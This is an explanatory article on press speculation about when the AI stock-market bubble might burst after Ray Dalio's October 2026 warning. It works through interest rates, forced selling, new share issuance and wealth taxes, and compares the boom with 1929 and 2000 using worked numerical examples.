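# When and how the AI bubble might burst: press speculation after Ray Dalio's October 2026 warning

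## What did Ray Dalio say in October 2026?

Throughout 2026, investors disagreed about whether the boom in the shares of artificial intelligence (AI) companies was a bubble, meaning a rise in prices well beyond what future earnings can justify. On 7 October, the American investor Ray Dalio told a business conference in Singapore that it was a bubble and was close to bursting. Journalists and investment writers wrote about the warning over the next two and a half weeks. The Motley Fool, a US investment publisher, asked when the bubble could burst and whether the rocket and AI company SpaceX could be the cause. Indian outlets linked Dalio's remarks to a fall that week in the Sensex and the Nifty, India's two main share indexes.

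Dalio founded Bridgewater Associates, which Fortune (2026) called the world's largest hedge fund in a January report from Davos. A hedge fund is a private investment pool, open mainly to institutions and wealthy people, whose managers can borrow to invest and can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. Dalio was formerly Bridgewater's chief investment officer, according to *Billionaire Ray Dalio's Blunt 6-Word Statement on AI Sends a Chilling Message*, a July Motley Fool article reprinted by Webull. In Davos he urged business leaders to look past daily news to the slower trends of conflict, Western government debt and technological change.

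### The setting

The Forbes Global CEO Conference is a yearly gathering of executives and investors. In 2026 it took place in Singapore on 7 and 8 October, according to a press release from the Thai cement maker SCG (LiveNews.co.nz, *SCG Shares Perspectives on Innovation and AI*, 2026). At another session on the first day, "A Brave New Risky World", held at the Shangri-La hotel, the hotelier Ho Kwon Ping named AI as one of three forces that would reorder the world over the next 25 years (Low, *‘Biggest paradigm shift since WWII’*, 2026).

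Other speakers in Singapore also worried about AI that Wednesday. A Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026), covered both the Forbes event and the Milken Institute Asia Summit. At the Milken event, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called loss of control over AI agents a real threat. Rohit Sipahimalani, chief investment officer of the Singapore state investor Temasek, thought the "AI narrative" was the biggest risk to the market, but added that the narrative seemed very strong for now. Dalio went further than Sipahimalani in expecting trouble soon.

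Forbes had also hosted Dalio four months earlier, at its Iconoclast Summit in New York. Webull reports that Bloomberg's Dani Burger interviewed him there on 3 June and that he discussed a possible AI bubble. The two events are easy to confuse because his quotations from June sometimes sound like those from October.

### His words and the reporters' words

The wording of the October remarks comes from news reports, not from a transcript or a recording, so the quotation marks deserve some care.

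The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried quotes Dalio directly on four points. He said AI was in a "classic bubble" and distinguished "how terrific a technology is" from "how terrific an investment is". He said the rise in interest rates and other changes had not "yet had a negative effect" elsewhere. He said of the start of the burst, "I think we're close to that."

The Indian news agency IANS reported the last quotation in almost the same words. Its article *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026) also quotes Dalio as saying that the world is "in the part of the cycle that is before that but approaching that" and, about rich people, "Everybody says 'I'm worth a billion dollars' but OK, try to spend that."

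The rest is paraphrase, including the part about borrowing. IANS reported that Dalio spoke of a large amount of debt being raised to fund AI investment, but neither agency quoted a sentence from him on the subject. Tan (2026), in *AI bubble may burst soon amid financing concentration, rising rates*, a report for Singapore's Business Times, put borrowing and its concentration near the top, so debt was very probably a real theme of the talk. The published quotations don't show how much debt Dalio considered dangerous, or whose. The statements that technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and finance a growing share of it with debt are background from IANS, not Dalio's.

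"Classic bubble" does look like a real quotation from Dalio. AsiaOne puts the words in quotation marks in the body of its report, and so does the summary above Tan's article. IANS uses the marks in its headline but not in its opening sentence, where the phrase reads as the agency's summary. Separate newsrooms agree on the two words, which is decent evidence, though none printed Dalio's full sentence.

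Dalio's October quotations don't show which kind of bubble he meant. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Peter Berezin of the investment research firm BCA Research sees AI as "primarily an earnings bubble rather than a valuation bubble". In a valuation bubble, buyers pay an unusually high multiple of a company's current profits. In an earnings bubble, the multiple may look ordinary because the boom has swollen profits to a level that will not last. Fortune compared this with banks before 2008. Both kinds fit the definition of a bubble given above, since the price is too high for the earnings still to come.

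Dalio also contrasted a technology with an investment. Suppose a company's future earnings are worth $40 a share today and a buyer pays $100. Even if the company delivers everything its engineers promised, the buyer loses $60. So Dalio was not predicting that AI would disappoint as a technology. Two weeks earlier, he had called AI one of the greatest forces for productivity and, in the same sentence, a bubble that would have "devastating effects on many people" (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*).

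### How close is "close to that"?

The headline claim that the bubble is about to burst depends on what "that" refers to in Dalio's quotation, which readers have to infer from the sentence each reporter put before it. AsiaOne's sentence paraphrases him as saying that the bubble would start to burst once higher rates began to hurt. On that reading, Dalio thought the world was close to the point at which borrowing costs do damage and prices begin to fall. IANS put the same words after a sentence saying that higher rates "could eventually" cause a burst, and opened its report with a bubble "nearing a bursting point". The two versions are compatible, but AsiaOne's fuller context supports the weaker claim that the process is close to starting, rather than the claim that a crash is near.

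"Cycle" is similarly imprecise. Dalio has long written about what he calls the Big Cycle, which Fortune described as a pattern of roughly 80 years that combines debt, wealth gaps, domestic political conflict and shifts in power between countries. If he meant that cycle in Singapore, "approaching" could cover several years. The surrounding remarks about interest rates and bursting suggest he meant the shorter rise and fall of a single boom, and the reporters took it that way.

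Dalio did not give a date or name a company in any of the remarks that the two agencies quoted.

Dalio named two triggers that could start a fall, as distinct from the high prices and debt that make one possible. The first was higher interest rates. The second was a need for cash, which IANS paraphrased as wealth taxes and other pressures to turn unrealised gains into money. His remark about being worth a billion dollars relates to this second trigger. It concerns paper wealth, the value of assets at current prices, which owners can spend only by selling or borrowing. If many of them sell at once, prices fall.

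Commentators began to stretch this second point within hours. Yahoo Finance posted on X that, according to Dalio, bubbles usually pop when people have to sell to spend their paper wealth. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ray Dalio's Warning* (2026), a short article based on that post, changes the trigger to household cash flow. It says that ordinary investors and consumers run low on savings and sell shares to pay everyday bills, so readers should follow savings rates. The quoted remark was about billionaires, and the investment site added the savings data itself. Its earlier article, *Ray Dalio warns the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026), gave a different impression of Dalio's view by tying everything to interest rates. It concluded that the next inflation figure mattered more to expensive AI shares than the companies' own results, but that conclusion was also the site's, not Dalio's.

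### The market on 7 October

Dalio spoke in a week when optimism about technology companies' earnings had helped lift the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 to record highs, according to IANS. Both are share indexes, single numbers that track the combined price of a fixed list of shares. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies, and the Nasdaq 100 covers 100 large non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, many of them in technology.

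An index can reach a record even when most of its shares are not doing well. Both indexes give bigger companies more weight, and IANS noted that the market's gains had become concentrated in a small number of technology stocks. Suppose five companies make up 30% of an index of 500. If each of the five rises by 10% and the other 495 don't change, the index rises by 3%. Likewise, a fall in a few AI companies could reduce the savings of people who think their money is spread across the whole market.

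Even those few companies' shares moved in different directions. Fortune reported that in the last week of July, Microsoft rose 18% and Amazon 10%, while Alphabet fell 4% and Meta nearly 10%, although all four had posted strong earnings. Fortune took this as a sign that shareholders had stopped rewarding AI spending for its own sake.

The bond market looked much worse. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at its current price, and it rises when the price falls. A bond that will pay $105 in a year yields 5% if bought for $100, but about 7.1% if the price drops to $98. Companies must then offer similar returns to borrow, so higher yields around the world had made AI infrastructure more expensive to finance, according to IANS. AsiaOne reported that borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in decades, and blamed higher energy prices and repeated bond sell-offs. Share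 prices had kept rising anyway because investors were confident in AI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). AsiaOne reported that the company planned to warn potential buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

US shares fell that Wednesday, and Dalio's remarks may have contributed. Traders in New York had time to react, because The Business Times published Tan's report at 1.16 pm in Singapore, more than eight hours before the New York exchanges opened. The record highs that IANS mentioned must therefore date from Monday or Tuesday. By the end of Wednesday's session, the S&P 500 was down just under 0.4% at about 7,807 and the Nasdaq 100 was down about 0.4% at roughly 31,170, according to the price tickers on the two 24/7 Wall St. pages. These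 figures are approximate because the two tickers differ slightly. They also show the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies down nearly 0.8% and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, down more than 1.2%.

That is a small fall. If investors had sold because of Dalio's warning, the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 should have dropped further than the rest of the market, but it dropped about a third as much as the index of small companies. One day's prices cannot rule out some effect from the warning, but they show no sign of a large effect.

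IANS published its report at 12.20 pm Indian time, in the middle of the trading day in Mumbai, so investors there could read the warning and trade on it before the market closed.

### The order of events

- 7 October: Dalio speaks in Singapore. The Business Times, IANS and Reuters report the remarks the same day, and Yahoo Finance and 24/7 Wall St. spread them among US retail investors.
- 8 October: the Indian magazine Business Today publishes its report. A newsletter, in The Business Index's *Ray Dalio Says the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), puts the need for cash ahead of interest rates and pictures "paper billionaires" queuing to cash out.
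- 11 October: the Motley Fool publishes its article on when the bubble could pop and whether SpaceX, which held its IPO in June, could be the cause.
- 24 October: the Motley Fool returns to the subject in a podcast.

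## How could higher interest rates or a need for cash burst a bubble?

The October news reports carried only a few sentences of Dalio's reasoning. He had explained the rest over the previous year, in an essay he posted on X in November 2025, a Bloomberg Television interview in June 2026 and a podcast that Fortune covered that August. Each time he made much the same argument, that a bubble bursts when people who own shares need cash and have to sell. "The pricking is the converting of wealth into money," he said in June, according to Bloomberg (2026). In his account, higher interest rates, wealth taxes and large sales of new shares can all contribute, because they either increase the need for cash or use up cash that would otherwise have gone into existing shares.

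Higher rates can also lower share prices when nobody needs cash at all, because they change what a future profit is worth today.

### Rates and the value of future profits

A share is a claim on profits that a company has yet to make. Money that arrives later is worth less than money now, since money now can earn interest in the meantime. If a safe bond pays 4% a year, $67.60 invested today grows to $100 in ten years, so nobody should pay more than $67.60 for a promise of $100 in ten years. If the bond pays 5%, $61.40 is enough. A rise of one percentage point has taken 9% off the value of the promise. The longer the wait, the bigger the loss:

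| Years until the $100 arrives | Value today at 4% | Value today at 5% | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96.20 | $95.20 | 1% |
| 10 | $67.60 | $61.40 | 9% |
| 30 | $30.80 | $23.10 | 25% |

Buyers of AI shares are mostly paying for profits they expect many years from now, so the lower rows apply to them more than the first.

Investors often estimate what a share is worth with a simple formula: price = next year's payout / (required return − growth). The required return is the yearly return that buyers demand, roughly the yield on a safe bond plus something extra for risk. Take a share that will pay $1 next year, with the payout growing by 5% a year forever. At a required return of 8%, it is worth $1 / 0.03, or $33.30. At 9%, it is worth $1 / 0.04, or $25. The price falls by a quarter even though the company will pay out the same amount. If the payout grows by 2% a year instead, the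 same change in required return lowers the price from $16.70 to $14.30, a drop of 14%.

The formula also shows how share prices can rise along with interest rates. If the required return goes from 8% to 9% and buyers raise their growth forecast from 5% to 6%, the gap between the two is still three points and the price is still $33.30. If buyers raise their forecast above 6%, the price rises.

In June, Dalio argued that rising long-term rates reduce the extra return that shares have usually offered over bonds, according to *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble levels* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company that earns $5 a year for every $100 of its share price gives the buyer 5%. That is one percentage point more than a 4% bond pays, which is some reward for the risk. If the bond pays 5.3% instead, the buyer is relying entirely on the company's profits growing.

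### Rates and the cost of borrowing

Suppose a company owes $100 billion at 5% and replaces those loans with new ones at 6%. Its yearly interest bill rises from $5 billion to $6 billion. If the company earns $10 billion a year before interest, the profit left for shareholders falls by a fifth, from $5 billion to $4 billion.

Higher rates take time to raise interest bills because most large companies borrow at fixed rates for several years. A rise in market rates costs them nothing until the old debt comes due. If a tenth of the $100 billion matures each year, the added annual interest is $100 million after the first year's refinancing and reaches $1 billion only after the tenth year's.

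Higher interest rates affect new projects immediately. If a company plans to borrow $10 billion to build a data centre that would earn $550 million a year, those earnings would cover the interest at 5% ($500 million) but not at 6% ($600 million), so a rise in rates gives the company a reason not to build it. Higher rates therefore hurt companies that must keep borrowing to keep building the most, which is why commentators took an interest in SpaceX's debt and in borrowing by the hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud data centres.

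### US rates in 2026

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, directly controls one short-term rate, the rate on overnight loans between banks, by setting a target range for it. On 16 September it voted 12 to 0 to raise the range (Federal Reserve, 2026), the first rise in three years according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026). On 28 October its committee voted 10 to 2 to leave the range at 3.75% to 4%, according to the official statement in Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). By 1 December traders had fully priced in another rise of a quarter point on 9 December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

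Long-term bond yields matter more for the sums above, and bond buyers and sellers determine them. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from the year's low of 3.96% on 27 February to its high of 5.31% on 5 October, according to Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026). Dalio spoke in Singapore two days after that peak. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Par Yield Remains 110 Basis Points Above March* (2026) reported the same figure for 5 October and 5.15% for 19 October, both from the US Treasury's daily series. In the first days of December, the yield was 5.06% in the Federal Reserve's series, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026).

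Between February and October, the yield rose from 3.96% to 5.31%. That reduced what $100 due in ten years is worth today from $67.80 to $59.60, or by about 12%. Yet the main US share indexes were at record highs in the week the yield peaked.

### Wealth and money

Dalio's second trigger, the need for cash, depends on the difference between paper wealth and money that people can actually spend.

Dalio illustrates this with a start-up. "You say I'm going to raise $50 million on a billion-dollar valuation," he said in Livewire Markets' *Ray Dalio's warning to investors*, and "now you're a billionaire."

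Suppose the company has 100 million shares after the deal, and new investors paid the $50 million for 5 million of them, or $10 each. Everyone then values the other 95 million shares at $10 too, making the company worth $1 billion on paper. The original owners' shares account for $950 million of that, so the founder falls a little short of being a billionaire. Only $50 million in cash has changed hands, and it went to the company rather than the founder.

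The owners of the 95 million shares can't all get $10. The investors who paid that price were probably the keenest in the market, and they have already bought what they wanted. If other buyers would take 20 million shares at $6, and the last 75 million would sell only at $3, the owners would collect $345 million for stakes they had counted as $950 million. Dalio acknowledges this about his own example in IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio Says US Facing Worse Than a Recession*: "Nobody would pay a billion dollars for that issue combined."

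Shares on a stock exchange work the same way. A small number of trades each day determines the price, and everyone values all the shares at that price.

Paper wealth can still be real. If the start-up eventually earns enough to justify a $1 billion price, its owners can live off the payouts without selling. Selling also doesn't drain cash from the market as a whole, because every seller's cash comes from a buyer. The danger is narrower than some of Dalio's phrases suggest, and arises when many owners have to sell in the same period and the people with cash will buy only at a much lower price.

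### How forced selling feeds on itself

Borrowing is the usual reason owners have to sell. An investor who buys shares partly with a broker's loan must keep their own stake above a certain percentage of the shares' value. If it falls below that level, the broker demands cash or sells the shares.

For example, an investor might own $100 of shares, $50 of it borrowed, with a broker who requires the investor's own stake to be at least 40% of the shares' value. If the price drops by 20%, the shares are worth $80 and the loan is still $50, so the stake is $30, or 37.5%. To get back to 40%, the investor sells $5 of shares and repays part of the loan.

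If thousands of investors are in the same position, their sales push the price down again, say by another 10%. This investor's remaining $75 of shares is then worth $67.50, against a loan of $45. The stake is now $22.50, a third of the total, and the investor must sell $11.25 of shares to get back to 40%. That is more than twice the first sale, although the price fell by only half as much.

Loans of this kind had reached a record $1.2 trillion in the United States by November 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst"* (2025), which also carries Dalio's essay. There he describes the same loop across a whole economy, with 1929 as his main case. People bought shares on credit without having to sell anything else first, and rising prices drew in more borrowers. When the loans came due and credit was harder to get, borrowers sold shares. Prices fell, some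 borrowers defaulted, the collateral behind other loans lost value, and lenders cut back further.

The spiral stops when buyers with cash decide that shares are cheap, or when a central bank makes cash easier to get. Dalio's essay describes an example of the second remedy from 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt's government had the central bank create money, which eased the cash shortage and lifted asset prices. That remedy would be harder to use for a central bank still fighting inflation, as the Federal Reserve was in autumn 2026.

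### New shares

In the August podcast, Dalio said that two forces usually burst a bubble, rising interest rates and a surge of new shares. "There's almost nothing that's easier to produce than stock," he told the host, Steven Bartlett, according to *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

A large supply of new shares can also create a need for cash. Suppose savers put $100 billion of new money into AI shares in a year, and AI companies sell $150 billion of new shares. Investors have to find the other $50 billion by borrowing, moving money from bonds or bank accounts, or selling AI shares they already hold. If they sell AI shares, the price of those older shares falls unless someone else wants them. Unlike a sale between two investors, a sale of new shares moves cash from investors to a company, which may spend it on chips and buildings.

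A wave of new shares is also a warning sign, because company founders know their businesses well and prefer to sell when the price is high. Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management, an investment firm, counts heavy issuance among four signs of a bubble. The others are extreme prices, investors who think shares are overpriced but expect them to rise anyway, and a rush of newcomers into the market. In one example from the podcast, the head of an AI company was raising hundreds of millions of dollars because he expected a downturn and wanted to buy struggling rivals. That sale adds to the supply of shares now, but it also gives the company cash to spend in a downturn.

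The size of the wave of share sales matters a good deal, and Dalio gave no threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed to go public by August, each at a possible valuation of around $1 trillion. The cash a company raises depends on how much of itself it sells, so one that sells 5% at a $1 trillion valuation takes $50 billion from investors.

### Wealth taxes

A wealth tax charges people on what they own rather than what they earn. Someone with $1 billion of shares and little cash would owe $20 million a year under a 2% tax, and would have to sell shares, borrow or use dividends to pay it.

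In his essay, Dalio wrote that US households own about $150 trillion, of which less than $5 trillion is cash or deposits, and that a yearly wealth tax of 1% to 2% would create a need for more than $1 trillion to $2 trillion in cash. That range is about right if the tax applies only to the richest tenth of households. By his figures, they own two thirds of the wealth, or about $100 trillion, and 1% to 2% of that is $1 trillion to $2 trillion.

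Actual proposals have been much narrower. The one that Wallstreetcn mentioned in November 2025 was a one-time 5% tax on billionaires in California. Dalio added that such a tax would fall only on the wealthy, but he left out the detailed sums and where the money goes. A government that collects $1 trillion spends it, and the people who receive it can save some of it or buy shares. Prices could still drop while the rich are selling, particularly for stakes in private companies, which always have few buyers. But the comparison with 1929 is loose, because a tax moves cash around, whereas a credit crunch makes it scarce.

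In the same essay, Dalio said he would prefer a tax of perhaps 5% to 10% on unrealised gains (increases in value that the owner has not turned into cash). That tax would also force some owners to sell.

Of the triggers Dalio names, a wealth tax has the least evidence behind it. He says the United States has never had one, so there is no American crash to test the idea against.

### Did rates rise before 1929 and 2000?

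Interest rates rose before share prices peaked in both 1929 and 2000. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised the rate at which it lent to banks from 3.5% to 5% during 1928, and to 6% in August 1929. Share prices peaked in early September and crashed in late October. The Federal Reserve later raised its policy rate in steps from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index peaked in March 2000. The ten-year Treasury yield also rose, from an average of about 5.3% in 1998 to about 6% in 2000, according to Federal Reserve data in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*.

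Rising rates are a poor guide to when a bubble will burst, because shares can keep climbing for months after the first increase. US shares nearly doubled between the start of 1928 and their 1929 peak, and rates were rising for much of that time. The Nasdaq Composite gained more than 80% between the first rate rise in June 1999 and its peak about eight months later. An investor who sold at the first increase would have been right that shares would eventually fall, but would have missed most of the final climb.

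Rates have also gone up for years without any crash. FRED's figures show the ten-year yield rising from an average of 3.95% in 1962 to 5.64% in 1968, and US shares rose by more than half over the same period. The S&P 500 lost roughly 25% between January and October 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates quickly, which seems to support Dalio. But shares recovered in 2023, even though the ten-year yield averaged about a percentage point more than in 2022. The investor Jeremy Grantham, whom Lichtenberg quotes in the August article, credits the launch of ChatGPT with the turnaround. In terms of the formula, buyers raised their growth forecasts by more than rates had raised the required return.

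The months before Dalio's speech belong on the same list, because yields had risen by 1.35 points since February and shares were at a record. The fall that followed is harder to explain. Between 7 October and early December, the S&P 500 fell by about 5.5% and the Nasdaq 100 by about 12.5%, based on closing prices from 24/7 Wall St. By then, yields were a quarter of a point below their peak, so if rates affected shares immediately, technology shares should have risen slightly. Higher rates may have had a delayed effect, since debt takes time to come due, but the fall may also have had some other cause.

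Share prices also affect bond yields. When investors are frightened of shares, they buy government bonds, and yields fall. Morningstar attributed the rise in yields on 1 December partly to a rebound in US shares the day before, which had reduced demand for safer assets. Three days later, yields dropped by about 0.07 points while shares were also falling. Mortgage News Daily's *Was it Data or Stocks?* (2026) left open how much of that drop was due to weak job growth and how much to the fall in shares. So a chart of yields and share prices can't show which one moved the other.

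History supports a modest version of Dalio's claim. Rising rates make an expensive market more fragile, and they came before the two crashes he cites most often, but they have also come before many ordinary years.

### What about strong profits?

Many investors reply that the biggest spenders on AI are very profitable, unlike many of the internet companies of 2000. On 3 August Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, said technology did not appear to be in a valuation bubble but might be in an earnings bubble.

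Dalio usually answers by distinguishing the technology from the investment, as he did again in Singapore. According to Saifutdinova's *AI market shows signs of a bubble, and it will eventually burst*, he told Bloomberg in June that he would bet on AI himself, but that the shares can be expensive. This is a fair answer to someone who buys because AI is impressive, but a weak one to an investor who has looked at the profits and thinks the price is reasonable.

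In his essay, Dalio argued that people who judge a bubble by asking whether companies will eventually earn enough misunderstand how bubbles end. Finding out can take years or decades. Long before then, the flow of money into the shares dries up, or the holders need cash for something else, usually to repay debt. On this view, a company's share price can collapse in the same month that it reports excellent results.

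I would be too quick, though, to treat profits and the need for cash as separate things.

A company that earns plenty of cash can pay for its own data centres and buy back its shares when others are selling. Dalio's trigger should therefore affect the richest companies least and those that build with outside funding most.

Yet today's profits also depend partly on the boom, because a cloud company's spending on chips is the chipmaker's revenue. If higher rates lead the cloud company to cancel a data centre, the chipmaker's profit falls too, and a share price that looked reasonable against last year's earnings no longer does. Dalio said in June that companies feel they must either spend "a ton of money" or lose their share of the market, which gives them little reason to stop early. According to Saifutdinova, Goldman Sachs analyst Jim Covello worries that the profit needed to justify the spending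 keeps growing, and that over the last couple of years businesses have moved further from knowing where it will come from.

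## When was the bubble expected to burst, and can anyone know?

Between November 2025 and October 2026, Dalio called AI a bubble at least six times, but journalists did not report him giving a date for its end. He did change his description of how far along it was. Researchers have had some success estimating how likely a crash is after a boom, but much less predicting when it will come.

### Dalio's warnings, one by one

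*Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Dalio told the business channel CNBC on 20 November 2025 that there was "definitely a bubble in markets", but that nothing had pricked it yet and "a lot can go up before the bubble bursts". According to *Ray Dalio says AI is in ‘the early stages of a bubble’* (Bove, 2026), he had put the euphoria at "about 80%" of its level before the crashes of 1929 and 2000. *‘Don’t sell just because there’s a bubble,’ says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2025) reports his view that the usual trigger is a central bank making borrowing more expensive, but "we're not going to have that now". He advised against selling just because there was a bubble, though he expected very low returns over the next ten years.

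On 5 January 2026 Dalio wrote on X that the AI boom was "in the early stages of a bubble". This is hard to reconcile with his 80% figure. The two remarks may describe different things, since a boom can grow large quickly and still last a long time. Either way, his warnings don't show the bubble getting steadily closer to bursting.

In a June interview, Dalio said his indicators of sentiment, concentration and valuation put the US market "close to—not at" the levels of 1929 and 2000. He also said the market would be particularly vulnerable between the US midterm elections of November 2026 and the presidential election of 2028. Lichtenberg reported that this second warning concerned government debt and political fights over taxes and spending. IANS included it in its October report on the AI bubble, where readers could easily mistake it for a forecast of when the bubble would burst.

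By August Dalio saw "classic signs" of a bubble, though he called a bubble "a degree thing" rather than something that either exists or doesn't. When the podcast host reminded him that Jeremy Grantham had described the biggest investment bubble in American history, he replied, "He's right," according to Lichtenberg. In September he said that the bubble would hurt many people "as it works itself through this", which could mean months or years, and in October he said "close".

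The table sets these remarks beside the S&P 500. The June interview falls within the climb between January and August.

| Date | Dalio's view | S&P 500 close | Change to next row | Change to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | A bubble, but nothing to prick it yet | 6,539 | +5.6% | +11.6% |
| 5 January 2026 | "Early stages" | 6,902 | about +13% | +5.7% |
| August 2026 (record high) | "Classic signs" | 7,774 to 7,819 | about −2% | −6% to −7% |
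| 30 September 2026, eight days after the September report | "Devastating effects" to come | 7,652 | +2.0% | −4.6% |
| 7 October 2026 | "Close" | about 7,807 | −6.5% | −6.5% |

The August figure is a range because it comes from two later closes. The index closed at 7,774 on 5 October, just below its August record, and passed it the next day, closing at 7,819.

An investor who sold everything on the day of the CNBC interview had missed a 19% rise by the time of the Singapore speech. On 4 December 2026 the index was still well above that investor's selling price, while someone who sold on the August warning was ahead by then. Dalio's view that shares were too expensive hardly changed between those dates, so the difference in outcome came almost entirely from timing.

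His forecast about interest rates went wrong sooner. In January he thought the Federal Reserve would "most likely" keep its policy loose, which could inflate the bubble further. The Fed raised rates in September instead, and by October higher rates were his main reason to expect a burst. It was sensible to change his mind when rates changed, but anyone who uses a trigger to predict when the bubble will burst must first predict the trigger, and Dalio had not managed that eight months ahead.

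Traders struggled to predict even whether the Fed would raise rates at its October meeting. That should have been much easier to predict than when the bubble would burst, because the decision had a known date and, in practice, two likely outcomes. In late September, less than five weeks before the decision, market prices implied a chance of more than 70% that rates would rise, and by 30 September the figure had dropped to 37%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed despite cooler inflation report* (2026). On 6 October it was 19.4%, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). The Fed left rates unchanged.

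### The Motley Fool and a checklist

In a July Motley Fool article that Webull reprinted, Sean Williams noted that Dalio had not specified when the bubble would burst. Williams instead reported Dalio's condition for a burst, which was a need to sell assets to pay debts.

Williams added his own argument that investors habitually overestimate how quickly businesses adopt a new technology and learn to profit from it. Companies bought internet equipment eagerly in the 1990s but did not make the most of it until after the dot-com bubble had burst, and Williams expected AI to follow the same pattern. If he is right, shareholders will run out of patience before the profits arrive. But he gave no figure for how much debt is too much or how long shareholders will wait, so his argument can't be used to predict the year of a crash.

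The publisher's article of 11 October put the matter as a question, and its podcast returned to the subject on 24 October.

InvestorPlace, another publisher of investment advice, tried to be more systematic. On 25 October, in *Our 13-Signal AI Bubble Checklist Says the Peak Isn’t Here Yet*, Lango (2026) judged seven of 13 warning signs to be present, but argued that strong chip orders and full data centres were evidence against a confirmed peak. Less than four weeks later, the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its October high.

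A checklist lets readers look at the same signs again next month, but this one has no rule for how many signs mean that the peak has passed, so seven out of 13 could support either answer. Chip orders are also a doubtful reassurance, because they reflect what customers are buying now, while share prices depend on what investors expect customers to buy later. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment that ran the early internet, reported sales growth of more than 60% for the quarter to October 2000, even though its shares had peaked in March that year.

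### US shares after 7 October

Dalio spoke the day after the S&P 500 closed at a record. The index finished at 7,818.95 on 6 October and slipped 0.2% on the 7th, according to WPTF's *Wall Street retreats from its record as stocks fall worldwide* (2026). The 24/7 Wall St. ticker showed a fall of nearly 0.4%, but 0.2% fits the closing levels better. Shares had been lower earlier in the day and partly recovered, as the headline of dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Modestly Lower But Well Off Worst Levels* (2026) indicates.

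The larger falls came later. On 14 October the index lost 1.1%, its fifth loss in the six days since the record. A report of faster inflation had raised expectations of another rate rise, and more expensive borrowing could slow the building of data centres, according to the Associated Press (AP) in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). On 22 October the index lost another 1.2%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 2.6%. Most US shares rose that day, but AI shares alone pulled the indexes down on worries that high interest rates threatened the boom, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026).

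The fall became serious in November. *Wall Street stages major comeback during Thanksgiving-shortened trading week* (Sinkewicz, 2026) called the week to 20 November a "historic AI-driven sell-off". The S&P 500 finished that week more than 10% below its October high, according to AP's *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026). It rose 5.6% the following week to 7,297.49, so it must have stood at about 6,910 on the 20th. That is 11.6% below its 6 October close and almost exactly its level on 5 January, when Dalio wrote of "early stages".

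The rebound week was the strongest since April 2025, but the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The S&P 500 rose to 7,404.20 on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). On 4 December, after news of unexpected job losses, it fell 1.47% to 7,297.07, according to ABC Bourse's *Wall Street efface ses gains de la semaine après un plongeon* (2026), and ended the week less than half a point from where it had started.

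Between 6 October and 1 December the Nasdaq Composite lost 10.1%, the S&P 500 5.3% and the Dow 1.1%. Indexes that depended more on technology shares fell further, as one would expect if investors were losing confidence in AI in particular.

The S&P 500 has had a correction, meaning a drop of 10% from a high, roughly every two years since the Second World War. At that rate, the chance of one arriving in the six and a half weeks after a randomly chosen day is about 6%. A correct warning from Dalio is less impressive than that figure suggests, because he had warned of a bubble six times in eleven months. The periods of six and a half weeks after each warning add up to about a third of two years, so someone who knew nothing and gave the same warning on the same six days would have had roughly a one in three chance of a correction soon after one of them.

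This calculation is a little unfair to him, because he didn't say the burst was close until October. AP's explanations for the October falls also match the trigger he named. Still, a correction is much smaller than what people usually call a burst. In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq fell 77% from its peak by October 2002, as Pringle recalled in September.

### How often do booms end in a crash?

Eugene Fama, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2013, doubts that "bubble" is a useful word. He takes it to mean a price rise after which a large fall is predictable, and he sees no good evidence that anyone can predict one. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested his claim in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019).

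The three economists studied the shares of US industries from 1926 to 2014. To count as a run-up, an industry's shares had to gain at least 100% in two years and beat the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to be up at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries merely recovering from a collapse. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more within the following two years.

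They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 (53%) ended in a crash. The chance of a crash grew with the size of the run-up, from about 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to about 80% for those that had beaten it by 150.

Fama was right, however, that average returns after a run-up were not unusually low. This is because the industries that didn't crash often kept rising. If five industries lose 40% and five gain 50%, the average gain is 5%. An investor who avoids all ten avoids the five losses but misses slightly larger gains.

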